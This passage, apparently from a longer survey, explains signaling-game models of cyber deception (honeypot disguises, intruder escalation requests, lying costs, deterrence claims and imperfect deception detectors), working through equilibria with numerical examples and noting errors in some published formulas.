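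The comparison with each type of machine is not enough to prove the result, because the test in the previous example is also worse than attacking a production machine and worse than withdrawing from a honeypot, yet it is the best choice when the attacker is unsure. Observing fails in the model of Çeker and colleagues because it gains too little for its cost. It costs a twentieth as much as attacking but brings only a fiftieth of the gain, 80 instead of 4,000. Observing 20 production servers would cost the attacker the same as attacking one but gain him only 1,600.

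### When production machines can't change their behavior

Pawlick and Zhu let the defender disguise any machine. On a working network, however, the defender may not be able to make a production machine look idle or busy at will, because the machine is needed for real work. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes this limit in a model of cyber-physical systems, including industrial ones, in which computers control physical equipment.

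The message in their game is a machine's liveness, or how active it appears, which can be high or low. Production machines look busy with a fixed probability γ, and the defender chooses only how often the honeypots do. The attacker sees whether a machine looks busy or quiet and decides whether to attack. In the numerical example, an attack has these payoffs:

| | Machine looks busy | Machine looks quiet |
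|---|---|---|
| Production machine | Attacker +30, defender −40 | Attacker +10, defender −20 |
| Honeypot | Attacker −110, defender +15 | Attacker −20, defender +5 |

If the attacker stays away, his payoff is zero, and so is the defender's if the machine is a production machine. If it is a honeypot, the defender loses 5 when it looks quiet and 85 when it looks busy, because making it look busy reduces his payoff by 80.

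Complete pooling is impossible if γ is strictly between 0 and 1. Production machines send both messages, and the defender can't make them copy the honeypots. Xu and colleagues show that the equilibrium instead takes one of three forms, depending on the share of honeypots. With γ = 0.5, the boundaries are at 12% and about 27.9%:

| Share of honeypots | Honeypots that look busy | Attacks on busy machines | Attacks on quiet machines | Defender's best average payoff |
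|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | 100% | 100% | 100% | −28.0 |
| 12% to 27.9% | 100% falling to 35% | 90% | 100% | −26.1 |
| Above 27.9% | 35% or less | 80% | 0% | −17.9 |

The average in the last column is the total payoff from all machines divided by the number of production machines, so it includes the upkeep of the honeypots that protect them. Without honeypots, the average would be −30.

The best share is just above 27.9%, and the simulation uses 28.9%. At that share, a machine that looks busy has about a 21% chance of being a honeypot, and one that looks quiet has about a 35% chance. Attacking a quiet machine is worthwhile only if its chance of being a honeypot is below a third, so the attacker leaves quiet machines alone. In Pawlick and Zhu's game, the attacker could never act on such a difference, because the defender would have moved production machines to the safer message.

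Adding more honeypots beyond this point doesn't reduce attacks on machines that look busy. Making a honeypot look busy lowers the defender's payoff by 80 and raises it by 100 if the honeypot is attacked, so the defender is willing to disguise some honeypots and not others only if the attacker attacks busy-looking machines 80% of the time. As the share of honeypots rises, the defender makes a smaller fraction of them look busy, and the attack rate stays at 80%. Each extra honeypot therefore only lowers the defender's payoff by its upkeep of 5.

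As in the simpler game, the optimum lies next to a sudden drop in the defender's payoff. Raising the share from 27.9% to 28.9% lowers the payoff by about 0.1 per production machine, while falling just below the boundary lowers it by about 8.

Xu and colleagues also report a case with γ = 0.85, in which production machines look busy most of the time. They state that once γ reaches 0.79, the defender does best with few enough honeypots that the attacker attacks everything, which gives an optimal honeypot share of about 19%. But under their payoffs, the defender averages −33.5 at that share and would average −28.7 just above the higher boundary of 23.5%, because the attacker would leave quiet machines alone and attack fewer of the busy ones. With the example's numbers, the higher boundary gives the better result for every possible γ.

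### Whether the players would learn the equilibrium

The best share of honeypots helps the defender only if the attacker plays its equilibrium strategy. Xu and colleagues therefore study fictitious play, a learning process in which each player assumes the opponent will keep choosing moves at the same rates as in the past and picks the best reply.

Each round starts with a new, randomly drawn machine. If it is a honeypot, the defender makes it look busy or quiet, whichever is more profitable given how often the attacker has attacked each kind so far. The attacker has a harder problem because he sees how many machines look busy but not which are honeypots. In the model, he knows the share of honeypots and how often production machines look busy, so he can use subtraction to work out how often honeypots look busy.

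For example, suppose an attacker knows that 28.9% of machines are honeypots and that production machines look busy half the time. Busy production machines should then make up about 35.6 of every 100 machines. If 45.7 of every 100 look busy, the other 10.1 must be honeypots, so about 35% of honeypots look busy. The attacker uses this figure to update his beliefs and decide whether to attack.

Xu and colleagues prove that the process converges to the equilibrium. Their proof reduces the game to a table in which the defender makes honeypots look busy or quiet, and the attacker attacks every machine, only busy ones, only quiet ones or none. Earlier work had shown that fictitious play converges in tables where one player has only two choices, provided that certain ties between payoffs do not occur. To avoid these ties, the defender has to set the share of honeypots slightly away from a boundary,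 and the theorem excludes one value of γ (0.25 with the example's payoffs).

In a simulation of 100,000 rounds with γ = 0.5, attack rates settled near 80% for busy machines and zero for quiet ones after roughly 10,000 rounds. The defender's average payoff approached −17.9 within 20,000 rounds.

Few intruders would make thousands of separate decisions against one network while its defenses stayed the same, although automated attacks might come closer to this. The attacker in the model also starts out knowing the share of honeypots and the normal behavior of production machines, which a real intruder would have to discover. Yet he ignores the results of his own attacks. After losing 110 in an attack, he could conclude that the machine was a honeypot, but he bases his estimate only on the overall number of busy machines.

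Convergence also doesn't mean the defender has chosen well. In the simulation with γ = 0.85, the players quickly learned the equilibrium in which the attacker attacks everything, and the defender's average payoff settled near −33.5.

### Deception on two layers

An attacker who can examine a machine in several ways may notice that its disguises don't match. In *Two-layer Deception Model Based on Signaling Games Against Cyber attacks*, Kamdem, Zemkoho and colleagues consider an attacker who has broken into a car's entertainment system and is trying to take control of the vehicle. The defender can show the attacker a fake screen on the application layer, where drivers use apps and displays, and send false messages between components on the network layer.

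The model requires both layers to indicate a normal system or both to indicate a honeypot, because the attacker would easily detect a mismatch. The defender therefore still has only two messages, as in Pawlick and Zhu's game, but the second layer changes the payoffs.

Kamdem and colleagues assume that an attacker loses more in a honeypot with two layers because he has to analyze both. A successful attack on a normal system is worth 15 to him in every version. If he ignored the signals and went by the share of honeypots alone, their figures would imply the following:

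| Layers used | Attacker's loss in a honeypot | Normal systems above which he attacks | Honeypots needed per 100 normal systems | Cost per honeypot | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 22 | 59.5% | 69 | 7 | 483 |
| Application only | 25 | 62.5% | 61 | 9 | 549 |
| Both | 30 | 66.7% | 51 | 15 | 765 |

With two layers, the defender can deter this attacker using fewer honeypots, but each honeypot costs so much more that the total cost is higher. That total excludes the cost of false signals, which is also higher with two layers.

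Kamdem and colleagues are more favorable, concluding that the better deterrence can justify the extra cost. In their simulations of the two-layer version, the attacker switches to attacking when 50% of systems are normal, although an attack at that share would lose him 7.5 on average. Their measure of effective deterrence multiplies the probability of deterring the attacker by the attacker's expected payoff. A more profitable attack therefore counts as better deterrence if the probability stays the same, so the measure is a poor guide to whether the second layer is worth buying.

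The two-layer game also provably has no equilibrium in which both players avoid randomizing. A false signal lowers the defender's payoff by 3 on the application layer and 5 on the network layer, so the defender has a reason to tell the truth that it lacked when false descriptions carried no penalty.

With these payoffs, the game has an equilibrium in which both sides randomize whenever normal systems make up less than two-thirds of the total. The defender never disguises normal systems but makes some honeypots look normal. The attacker leaves apparent honeypots alone and attacks 32% of the systems that look normal. For example, if half of all systems are honeypots, the defender disguises half of the honeypots. A system that looks normal then has a two-thirds chance of being normal, which makes the attacker indifferent between attacking and withdrawing.

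The 32% attack rate makes the defender indifferent about disguising a honeypot. A honeypot presented truthfully is not attacked and gives the defender a payoff of −15. Disguising it lowers that payoff to −23, including the false signals, but adds 25 if the attacker falls for it. At a 32% attack rate, the expected gain is 8, which offsets the drop from −15 to −23. Because this rate doesn't depend on the share of honeypots, adding more of them would not stop the attacks on normal systems.

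## Under what conditions do types reveal themselves?

In the escalation game and the simple honeypot game, the types stay hidden because one type always gains by copying the other, and copying is free. To see what would change this, suppose type A sends one message, type B sends another, and the receiver knows which type sends which. Let G be what a type would gain if the receiver mistook it for the other type, and let C be the extra cost of sending the other type's message. The types can separate only if

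G_A ≤ C_A and G_B ≤ C_B

When messages are free, both costs are zero, so for types to reveal themselves, each must be at least as well off when the receiver recognizes it as when the receiver mistakes it for the other. This can happen when the two sides' interests overlap. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a worker who knows her own ability and a firm with one demanding job and one undemanding job. If an able worker would find the undemanding job boring and a less able worker would find the demanding job too stressful, either type can tell the firm the truth. If the demanding job is also better paid, so that both types want it, a less able worker would claim high ability and the firm would learn nothing from the claim.

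Intruders and defenders seldom have such common ground, so separation on a network usually depends on costs or proof.

### Raising the cost of imitation

In the escalation game, an intruder gains 4 from a permit and loses 6 from a refusal, while a legitimate user gains or loses 2. Suppose the defender accepts requests only in person at a help desk. The visit barely lowers a legitimate user's payoff, but it lowers an intruder's by c, whatever the defender decides. If only legitimate users made requests, an intruder could gain 4 − c by copying them, so the types separate when c is above 4.

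| Intruder's cost, c | Intruders who ask (10% of users are intruders) | Defender's payoff | Intruders who ask (50% of users are intruders) | Requests permitted | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.4 | 40% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.4 | 40% | 90% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.8 | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |

When intruders are rare, raising the cost moves the outcome directly from pooling to separating. When they make up half of the users, the game starts in the semi-separating equilibrium, and raising the cost from 0 to 3 doesn't reduce the number of intruders who ask, because the defender permits more requests, which offsets the intruder's extra cost. Legitimate users' payoff rises from 0.4 to 1.6, but the defender gains nothing until the cost passes 4.

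A cost above 4 also removes the equilibrium in which nobody asks. An intruder would lose by asking even if the defender permitted the request, so under the intuitive criterion the defender must attribute an unexpected request to a legitimate user.

The cost has to fall mainly on intruders. If the visit cost everyone 3, a legitimate user would lose by asking even if the defender were certain to permit it, while an intruder would still gain 1. The defender would then have to refuse, so nobody would ask.

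When the defender is the sender, separation can leave the defender worse off. With Pawlick and Zhu's payoffs, the defender gains 11 if the attacker mistakes a production machine for a honeypot, and 5 if he mistakes a honeypot for a production machine. Truthful descriptions are therefore an equilibrium only if the two disguises carry penalties of at least 11 and 5, respectively. If half the machines are honeypots, truthful descriptions would give the defender −5 per machine, because the attacker would attack every production machine and avoid every honeypot. If disguises carried no penalty, he would withdraw and the defender would get 0.5 per machine.

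The same reasoning applies to the model by Xu and colleagues, in which making a honeypot look busy costs 80. If it cost more than 100, no honeypot would look busy, so a busy machine would certainly be real. The model's assumptions exclude this case by requiring the cost to be below 90.

### From cheap talk to proof

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) uses a single model to connect messages with no penalty for lying to messages that can be proved. The sender's type is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver to overestimate it. The penalty for a false claim grows with its distance from the truth, and a number k sets the weight of this penalty. At k = 0 the model reduces to Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model. As k grows without limit, the sender comes close to telling the truth.

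At every intermediate value of k, senders exaggerate and the receiver allows for it. A sender who told the truth would do worse, because the receiver would assume the usual exaggeration and infer a lower type. Types near the top run out of higher claims, so they all make the highest one. Kartik proves that this prevents full separation however large k is, provided that each type's penalty for a claim is smallest when the claim is true.

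The earlier cheap-talk example, in which the sender wants an action 1/20 higher than the receiver does, shows how much difference the cost makes. Suppose each player loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal, and a lie costs k times the square of its size. Kartik's conditions then give:

| Cost of lying | What the receiver can learn | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (cheap talk) | At most which of three ranges contains the type | Claims have no fixed meaning |
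| k = 1 | The exact type, if it is below about 0.93 | Up to about 0.07 |
| k = 10 | The exact type, if it is below about 0.992 | Up to about 0.008 |
| Lying is impossible | The exact type | None |

A finite penalty for lying can be enough to separate two types completely, because the only available lie is large. In Kartik's model, by contrast, there is always a slightly higher type to imitate, and a very small lie carries almost no penalty.

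The last row describes verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) studies such games between sellers and buyers. Suppose a supplier's security score is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the supplier can prove it to a customer or stay silent. If every supplier stayed silent, the customer would assume the average of 5.5, so suppliers with 6 or more would prove their scores. The customer would then assume that silent suppliers average 3, so suppliers with 4 or 5 would prove theirs too. This continues until every supplier with a score above 1 has a reason to prove it.

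This unraveling depends on the customer knowing that every supplier has proof to offer, but some honest users on a network have none. Suppose a company's network has 900 staff, who were issued hardware keys that prove their identity, and 100 intruders, who have no keys. If all the staff have their keys with them, any request made without a key comes from an intruder. If 45 staff have lost their keys, the escalation game applies again to the 145 users without one. In its semi-separating equilibrium, the defender permits 60% of requests made without a key, and 18 of the intruders make requests, as do the 45 staff.

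In Kartik's model, the sender's cost of lying depends on the literal claim, regardless of what the receiver believes. Eilat and Neeman (2023) instead make the cost depend on whether the sender misleads the receiver, since a receiver who doesn't believe a false claim isn't deceived by it. Kartik's model fits most technical disguises better, because fake traffic takes the same work to produce whether or not it fools anyone.

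### When disguising a server stops an attack

In the denial-of-service game by Çeker and colleagues, the main drawback of a disguise is its effect on customers. A real server poses as a honeypot by acting as if the attack had succeeded in slowing it down, and legitimate customers may experience the same slowdown.

If the attacker attacks a real server, the defender loses 4,000 and the attacker gains 4,000, minus his attack cost of 600. If he attacks a honeypot, he loses 600 and the defender benefits from watching the attack. If he retreats, he gets zero. The disguise costs the defender 50, plus the value of any service lost to the slowdown.

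These payoffs allow several outcomes:

| Signals | Attacker's response | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Attacks real servers only | Each disguise costs at least as much as it would gain |
| Truthful | Retreats from everything | An attack costs more than it gains, even against a real server |
| Everything looks real | Attacks everything | Real servers are common, and posing as one is worthwhile only for a honeypot |
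| Everything looks like a honeypot | Retreats from everything | Honeypots are common, and posing as one is worthwhile for a real server |

The first outcome occurs only if the lost service is worth at least 3,950, so the direct cost of 50 hardly matters. A busy online shop might lose that much by slowing down, while a backup server with few users probably would not.

In the last outcome, disguise prevents an attack. The attacker would attack a server that looked real, but he can't tell which of the apparent honeypots are real. He stays away only if fewer than 15% (600/4,000) of the servers are real. The defender would therefore need almost six honeypots for every real server, which is demanding for a defense that Çeker and colleagues present as cost-effective.

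They also map the equilibria for different attack and service rates. Signals are truthful when the attack rate is below about half the service rate, and all servers look like honeypots when the two rates are closer. But in these pooling equilibria, the attacker would respond the same way to a server that looked real, so a real server would be giving up service for a disguise that made no difference. That can't be an equilibrium. The printed conditions allow it, apparently because an inequality was divided by a negative number without being reversed. The boundary at half the service rate is therefore not a reliable guide for a defender.

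### Signaling the power to retaliate

A defender may also want to signal strength. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a defender whose ability to retaliate is either strong or weak. Demonstrating a cyber weapon can make it useless, because the target may fix the flaw it exploits, so the defender can only make a free and unverifiable claim. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then receives an imperfect indication of whether he attacked, and decides whether to retaliate.

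The working paper that preceded it, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), gives a numerical example. Of all defenders, 40% are strong. An alarm sounds with 80% probability after an attack and 45% probability without one. The payoffs are:

| | Defender retaliates | Defender does not retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a strong defender | Attacker −3, defender −0.1 | Attacker +1, defender −1 |
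| Attack on a weak defender | Attacker −2, defender −0.35 | Attacker +1, defender −1 |
| No attack | Attacker −2.6, defender −0.8 | Both 0 |

If defenders always told the truth and the attacker believed them, he might attack strong defenders 33% of the time and weak ones 41% of the time. A weak defender would then lie, because claiming to be strong would reduce its expected loss from 0.41 to 0.33.

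The attacker might instead attack weak defenders every time, expecting them always to retaliate. A strong defender would then claim to be weak. It would be certain to be attacked, but by retaliating it would lose only 0.1 instead of 0.33. Welburn and colleagues prove that one type or the other always has a reason to lie.

A signal can be informative in equilibrium without fully revealing the defender's type. In one semi-separating equilibrium, strong defenders always claim to be strong, and weak defenders make the same claim 44% of the time. A claim of strength is then true 60% of the time.

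Surprisingly, the attacker attacks 87% of defenders who claim strength and only 41% of those who admit weakness. Holding back doesn't protect him from defenders who claim strength, because they retaliate whether or not they receive an alarm. Those who admit weakness retaliate only after an alarm, so he has a reason to hold back. The overall attack rate is 71.5%, compared with 77.2% in an equilibrium where he ignores the claims.

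That comparison makes signaling look like a deterrent, but the same numbers allow two other equilibria in which the attacker ignores the claims:

| Equilibrium | Attack rate | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy signals | 71.5% | −0.32 |
| Claims ignored, the working paper's comparison | 77.2% | −0.38 |
| Claims ignored, retaliation only after an alarm | 40.9% | −0.38 |
| Claims ignored, constant attack and retaliation | 100% | −0.25 |

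The working paper prints −0.298 and −0.36 for the first two payoffs, but its formulas give the figures above. Noisy signals lead to fewer attacks than two of the alternatives and more than the third. They leave the defender worse off than constant attack and retaliation does. Whether signaling deters attacks therefore depends on what the players would have done without it. Welburn and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how players reach one equilibrium rather than another.

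In a second example, signaling raises the attack rate from 26% to 73% and still improves the defender's payoff, from −0.260 to −0.249. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". More attacks mean fewer mistaken retaliations, and most of the extra attacks fall on strong defenders, who gain the most from responding. The improvement is only about 1% of the defender's loss from an unanswered attack, so a small error in the payoffs could reverse it.

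*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), on which the model builds, finds that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the attackers responsible are hard to identify. In models with detectors, the chance of catching a lie can also take the place of a lying cost.

### What a defender can conclude from behavior

In a separating equilibrium, a defender can reliably infer a sender's type from a message only if the model has the senders' costs right. At the help desk, a cost of 5 keeps all intruders away, so every request comes from a legitimate user. But if one intruder in ten is an employee who can visit the desk at no cost, that intruder will make a request too. In a company with 900 legitimate users and 100 intruders, the defender would receive 910 requests and permit all of them, including 10 from intruders.

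Costs can also change without the defender noticing. If cheaper forged staff passes cut an intruder's cost from 5 to 3, all 100 intruders would start asking for administrator rights. The defender would still permit every request, because intruders would make up only 10% of those who asked. The number of requests would rise from 900 to 1,000, but a new project could cause the same increase if more staff needed administrator rights for it.

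The defender would need evidence from outside the game to tell pooling from separation. For example, a thorough check of 50 approved requests would find about five intruders under pooling and none under separation.

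## What changes when deception can sometimes be detected?

Deception on a real network tends to leave detectable signs. Pawlick and Zhu describe two tests for honeypots, either of which can be wrong. A program called Honeypot Hunter sets up a fake mail server and checks whether a proxy server will relay traffic back to it. The other test looks for virtual machines, which defenders often use to host honeypots. Certain processor instructions take longer on a virtual machine than on a physical one, so a slow result suggests a honeypot.

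The test in the earlier honeypot example had a fixed cost and always gave the right answer. Pawlick and Zhu replaced it with a detector that costs nothing but makes mistakes, and called the result a signaling game with evidence. They solved it numerically for a few cases. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, later worked out its equilibria in general.

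### How the detector works

The defender chooses how each machine looks. The detector then raises an alarm with probability β if the appearance is false and α if it is true, where β is at least α. The attacker sees both the appearance and any alarm before deciding whether to attack. Neither player can influence the detector.

The attacker updates his beliefs in two steps. He first uses the appearance m to get μ(θ | m), as in the basic game. He then treats that posterior as a new prior and updates it on the evidence e, which is either an alarm or silence:

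μ(θ | m, e) = λ(e | θ, m) μ(θ | m) / Σ λ(e | θ′, m) μ(θ′ | m)

Here λ(e | θ, m) is the probability that a machine of type θ with appearance m produces evidence e. Suppose that 185 of 1,000 machines that look like production machines are honeypots, and that a detector of false appearances raises an alarm for 90% of these honeypots but also for 30% of the real production machines. It then flags about 167 honeypots and 245 production machines, so an alarm raises the probability that a machine is a honeypot from 18.5% to 40.5%, while no alarm lowers it to about 3%.

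If α and β are equal, the alarms are uninformative and the game reduces to cheap talk. If the detector never errs, the attacker knows every machine's type. Kartik's model connects similar extremes by varying how much a lie reduces the sender's payoff. Here, lying itself carries no penalty, and only the chance of exposure varies.

Pawlick and colleagues also assume that the attacker wants to identify each machine correctly and that the defender wants him to misidentify both types. These assumptions fit honeypots but not the escalation game, where a legitimate user wants the defender to recognize him. Their results therefore don't apply directly to intruders who pose as users.

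Adding a detector doesn't lead different types of machine to choose different appearances. If appearances revealed every machine's type, the attacker would ignore the alarms, so separation would fail as it does without a detector.

### Five ranges of honeypot share

Pawlick and colleagues' main example uses the detector just described, with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3. As before, the attacker gains 15 from attacking a production machine and loses 22 from attacking a honeypot. Let h be the share of machines that are honeypots.

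If every machine looks like a production machine, the attacker attacks despite an alarm when

15 × 0.3(1 − h) > 22 × 0.9h

This holds if h is below 18.5%. He attacks a machine that raises no alarm if h is below 82.7%.

If every machine looks like a honeypot, only the production machines are disguised. They set off most of the alarms, so an alarm now makes the attacker more willing to attack. He attacks machines with an alarm if h is below 67.2%, but machines without one only if h is below 8.9%.

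Pawlick (2018), in *Game Theory for Cyber Deception*, writes out all four boundaries. Each has the form aG / (aG + bL), where G is the attacker's gain from a production machine, L is his loss from a honeypot, and a and b are the probabilities that a production machine and a honeypot, respectively, produce the evidence he sees. The boundaries divide the possible networks into five ranges:

| Share of honeypots | Appearance in equilibrium | Attacker's response |
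|---|---|---|
| Below 8.9% | All alike, with either appearance | Attacks everything |
| 8.9% to 18.5% | All look like production machines | Attacks everything |
| 18.5% to 67.2% | Mixed | Depends on appearance and alarms |
| 67.2% to 82.7% | All look like honeypots | Withdraws from everything |
| Above 82.7% | All alike, with either appearance | Withdraws from everything |

Alarms affect what the attacker does only in the middle range. Elsewhere, one type is so common that an alarm can't change his mind.

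### Why machines can't all look alike in the middle range

Suppose the attacker believes appearances unless an alarm sounds. The detector misses 10% of false appearances, so those mislead him. It also raises a false alarm on 30% of true appearances, which leads him to disbelieve them. With this detector, the defender therefore misleads the attacker more often with true appearances than with false ones.

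Detection undermines pooling. If every machine looks like a production machine and h is in the middle range, the attacker attacks only the machines that raise no alarm, which are 70% of the production machines and 10% of the honeypots. The defender wants attacks on honeypots, but a disguised honeypot raises an alarm 90% of the time, while an undisguised one would raise a false alarm only 30% of the time.

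To keep honeypots from switching, the attacker would have to attack no more than a third of the apparent honeypots that raise an alarm. But he would then attack a production machine disguised as a honeypot only 30% of the time instead of 70%, so the defender would disguise production machines. No off-path belief prevents both deviations. Pooling on the honeypot's appearance fails similarly. Pawlick and colleagues prove that the middle range has no pooling equilibrium unless the detector misses lies exactly as often as it raises false alarms.

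Complete honesty can't be an equilibrium either. If the defender never disguised a machine, every alarm would be false, so the attacker would ignore them all and the defender would again gain by lying. The equilibrium therefore has to be semi-separating, with the defender disguising some machines of each type.

### The mix at 40% honeypots

Let q be the share of production machines that the defender disguises as honeypots, and r the share of honeypots that it shows honestly. The attacker trusts the appearance of a machine that raises no alarm, and randomizes after an alarm. He randomizes only if attacking and withdrawing have the same expected payoff, which gives one condition for each appearance:

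- Looks like a production machine, with an alarm: 15 × 0.6(1 − q) × 0.3 = 22 × 0.4(1 − r) × 0.9
- Looks like a honeypot, with an alarm: 15 × 0.6q × 0.9 = 22 × 0.4r × 0.3

The second condition gives q = 0.326r. Substituting this into the first gives r = 0.74 and q = 0.24, so the defender shows about 74% of honeypots honestly and disguises about 24% of production machines. In a network of 100 machines, the attacker would see the following on average:

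| What the attacker sees | Production machines | Honeypots | Chance of a honeypot | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like production, no alarm | 31.9 | 1.0 | 3% | 100% |
| Looks like production, alarm | 13.7 | 9.3 | 41% | 17% |
| Looks like a honeypot, no alarm | 1.5 | 20.8 | 93% | 0% |
| Looks like a honeypot, alarm | 13.1 | 8.9 | 41% | 83% |

After an alarm, the attacker attacks at rates of one in six and five in six, which make the defender indifferent about disguising either type of machine. An honest production machine is attacked with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/6, or 75%, and a disguised one with probability 0.9 × 5/6, also 75%. For a honeypot, both figures are 25%. In general, when β is greater than 1 − α, the attacker attacks β / (α + β) of the production machines and α / (α + β) of the honeypots throughout the middle range.

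The defender in effect chooses the mix by splitting the network into two groups, machines that look like production machines and machines that look like honeypots. Honeypots make up 18.5% of the first group and 67.2% of the second, the two ends of the middle range. At either share, an alarm leaves the attacker undecided. As the overall share of honeypots rises, the second group grows and the first shrinks.

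Pawlick and colleagues' general formulas for this mix give different numbers, with 87% of honeypots shown honestly and 12% of production machines disguised. The attacker would then do best to ignore the alarms, so that mix can't be the equilibrium. The formulas use the probabilities of silence where the probabilities of an alarm belong, and the formulas for more cautious detectors have the opposite error. Pawlick's slides and a chapter by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, repeat the mistake. The graph in the original work is correct. When 28% of machines are honeypots, it shows 47% of honeypots presented honestly and 9% of production machines disguised, which agrees with the two conditions above.

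### How a deceiver can gain from being detectable

Without a detector, an attacker facing 60 production machines and 40 honeypots attacks all of them. With the detector, he attacks 45 production machines and 10 honeypots.

The defender gains 11 for each of the 15 production machines that the attacker now leaves alone, because an attack gives the defender −10 and a machine left alone gives +1. But the defender also loses the payoff of 5 for observing an attack on each of 30 honeypots. The defender's total payoff therefore rises by 165 − 150 = 15, which raises the average from −4 to −3.85 per machine. The attacker gives up 15 successful attacks worth 15 each but avoids 30 honeypots that would have lost him 22 each, so his average payoff rises much more, from 0.2 to 4.55.

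Raising the share of honeypots from 40% to 42% reverses the detector's effect on the defender's payoff. At 42%, an attacker without the detector withdraws, and the defender's average payoff is 0.58. With the detector, he attacks three-quarters of the production machines, and the payoff falls to about −3.7.

The same calculation for other detectors shows that the defender's payoff doesn't move steadily in one direction as detection improves:

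| Share of honeypots | No detector | β = 0.8, α = 0.5 | β = 0.9, α = 0.3 | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −7.00 | −7.00 | −5.55 | −8.00 |
| 40% | −4.00 | −2.69 | −3.85 | −6.00 |
| 42% | 0.58 | −2.54 | −3.68 | −5.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.92 | −3.00 | −5.00 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −3.00 |

Pawlick and colleagues find the same pattern in their graphs. With 40% honeypots, the defender does best against the least accurate of their three detectors, and with 10% it does best against the most accurate. They explain that when honeypots are scarce, an attacker with a poor detector is "reckless" and attacks everything regardless of the evidence, while a better detector gives him a reason to be selective.

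However, the defender gains only because the detector makes mistakes. A selective attacker spares honeypots, which the defender wants him to attack, and spares production machines only when the detector wrongly flags them. With the 90% detector, he spares a quarter of the production machines. A perfect detector would remove those errors, and the last column is lower than the first in every row. Pawlick and colleagues suggest that defenders should not always try to eliminate leaks, since signs of deception can deter attacks. But at these payoffs, a leak helps the defender only if honest machines also look suspicious fairly often.

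The 90% detector is even less favorable to a defender who can choose the number of honeypots. With the detector, deterring every attack requires 67.2% of machines to be honeypots instead of 40.5%, or about 205 honeypots for every 100 production machines instead of 69. If the total number of machines is fixed, the defender's best payoff falls from 0.59 to 0.33. The defender gains only in networks with too few honeypots to deter an attacker without a detector.

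In earlier numerical work with the weaker detector in the table, Pawlick and Zhu had found a range where both players benefited. The defender gained when production machines made up about 60% to 70% of the network, but at 50% its payoff dropped from 0.5 to about −2. Under the three imperfect detectors they tested, equilibria without randomization existed with 10% and 80% honeypots, but not with 40%. The later formulas reproduce these results.

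### Detectors that encourage the truth

Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if its false alarm rate is higher than its rate of missed lies, and conservative if it is lower. The detector with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3 is aggressive, while one with β = 0.7 and α = 0.1 is conservative. They measure a detector's quality by β − α, which is 0.6 for both.

With the conservative detector, a lie misleads a trusting attacker 30% of the time and the truth misleads him only 10% of the time, so lying is again the better way to deceive. Pawlick and colleagues prove more generally that, when the attacker has equal stakes in identifying each type, at least half of all appearances are true with an aggressive detector and at most half with a conservative one. This holds in the three inner ranges of honeypot share, but not in the two outer ranges, where all the machines can take on either appearance.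 In the middle range, 75% of appearances are true with the aggressive detector used here and 25% with the conservative one.

This honesty matters less than it sounds, because an attacker who knows that 75% of appearances are false can reverse them and learn just as much as if 75% were true. In the middle range, he attacks 75% of production machines and 25% of honeypots whichever detector is used, so neither side's payoff depends on whether the defender usually lies or usually tells the truth.

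In the ranges on either side of the middle one, an aggressive detector also leads every machine to look like the same type. With equal stakes, this is always the more common type. *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) calls this behavior "majority-truthful" because only machines of the less common type lie.

The result depends on the stakes being equal. If the attacker lost 90 instead of 22 by attacking a honeypot, a network with 40% honeypots would fall in the range where every machine looks like a honeypot, and only 40% of the machines would be what they appear to be.

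The theorem also covers only the equilibria that Pawlick and colleagues derive. With equal stakes, 15% honeypots and the aggressive detector, they list one equilibrium, in which everything looks like a production machine and the attacker attacks everything. But the defender could also disguise all the honeypots as production machines and 45% of the production machines as honeypots. The attacker would still attack everything, so neither side would have a reason to change, and only 47% of the machines would look like what they are.

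### What the attacker gains from a better detector

Based on numerical experiments, Pawlick and colleagues also claim that a higher-quality detector never lowers the attacker's payoff if the difference between its error rates stays the same. They further claim that, for a given quality, the attacker does best when false alarms and missed lies are equally common. They leave the proofs of both claims to future work.

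Both claims follow from the attack rates in their equilibria. Write A for 15(1 − h), the attacker's average gain if he attacks every production machine, and B for 22h, his average loss if he attacks every honeypot. In the middle range, his payoff is

½ [A − B + (A + B)(β − α) / (1 + d)]

where d is the difference between the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed lies, ignoring its sign. At 40% honeypots with the 90% detector, d is 0.2 and the formula gives 4.55, as before. Outside the middle range, he gets A − B by attacking everything or zero by withdrawing, whichever is higher. The middle range is exactly where the formula gives him more than either. His payoff therefore never falls as β − α rises, and never rises as d increases.

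In practice, an attacker who loosens his alarm threshold changes both error rates and usually the detector's quality too. Equal error rates are still best for him as long as the detector catches fewer additional lies with each further increase in false alarms.

Pawlick and colleagues also prove that the attacker's equilibrium strategy guarantees him the same payoff however the defender disguises machines. In the example, he attacks 75% of production machines and 25% of honeypots whether the defender always lies, always tells the truth or mixes the two. The defender has no such guarantee, but in their numerical experiments the defender almost always gained when the attacker departed from his equilibrium strategy.

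### When one side misjudges the detector

These equilibria require both sides to know α and β. Pawlick and Zhu acknowledge in a footnote that they assume the defender knows how good the attacker's detection is. This is a strong assumption, because the attacker may be testing for deception in private.

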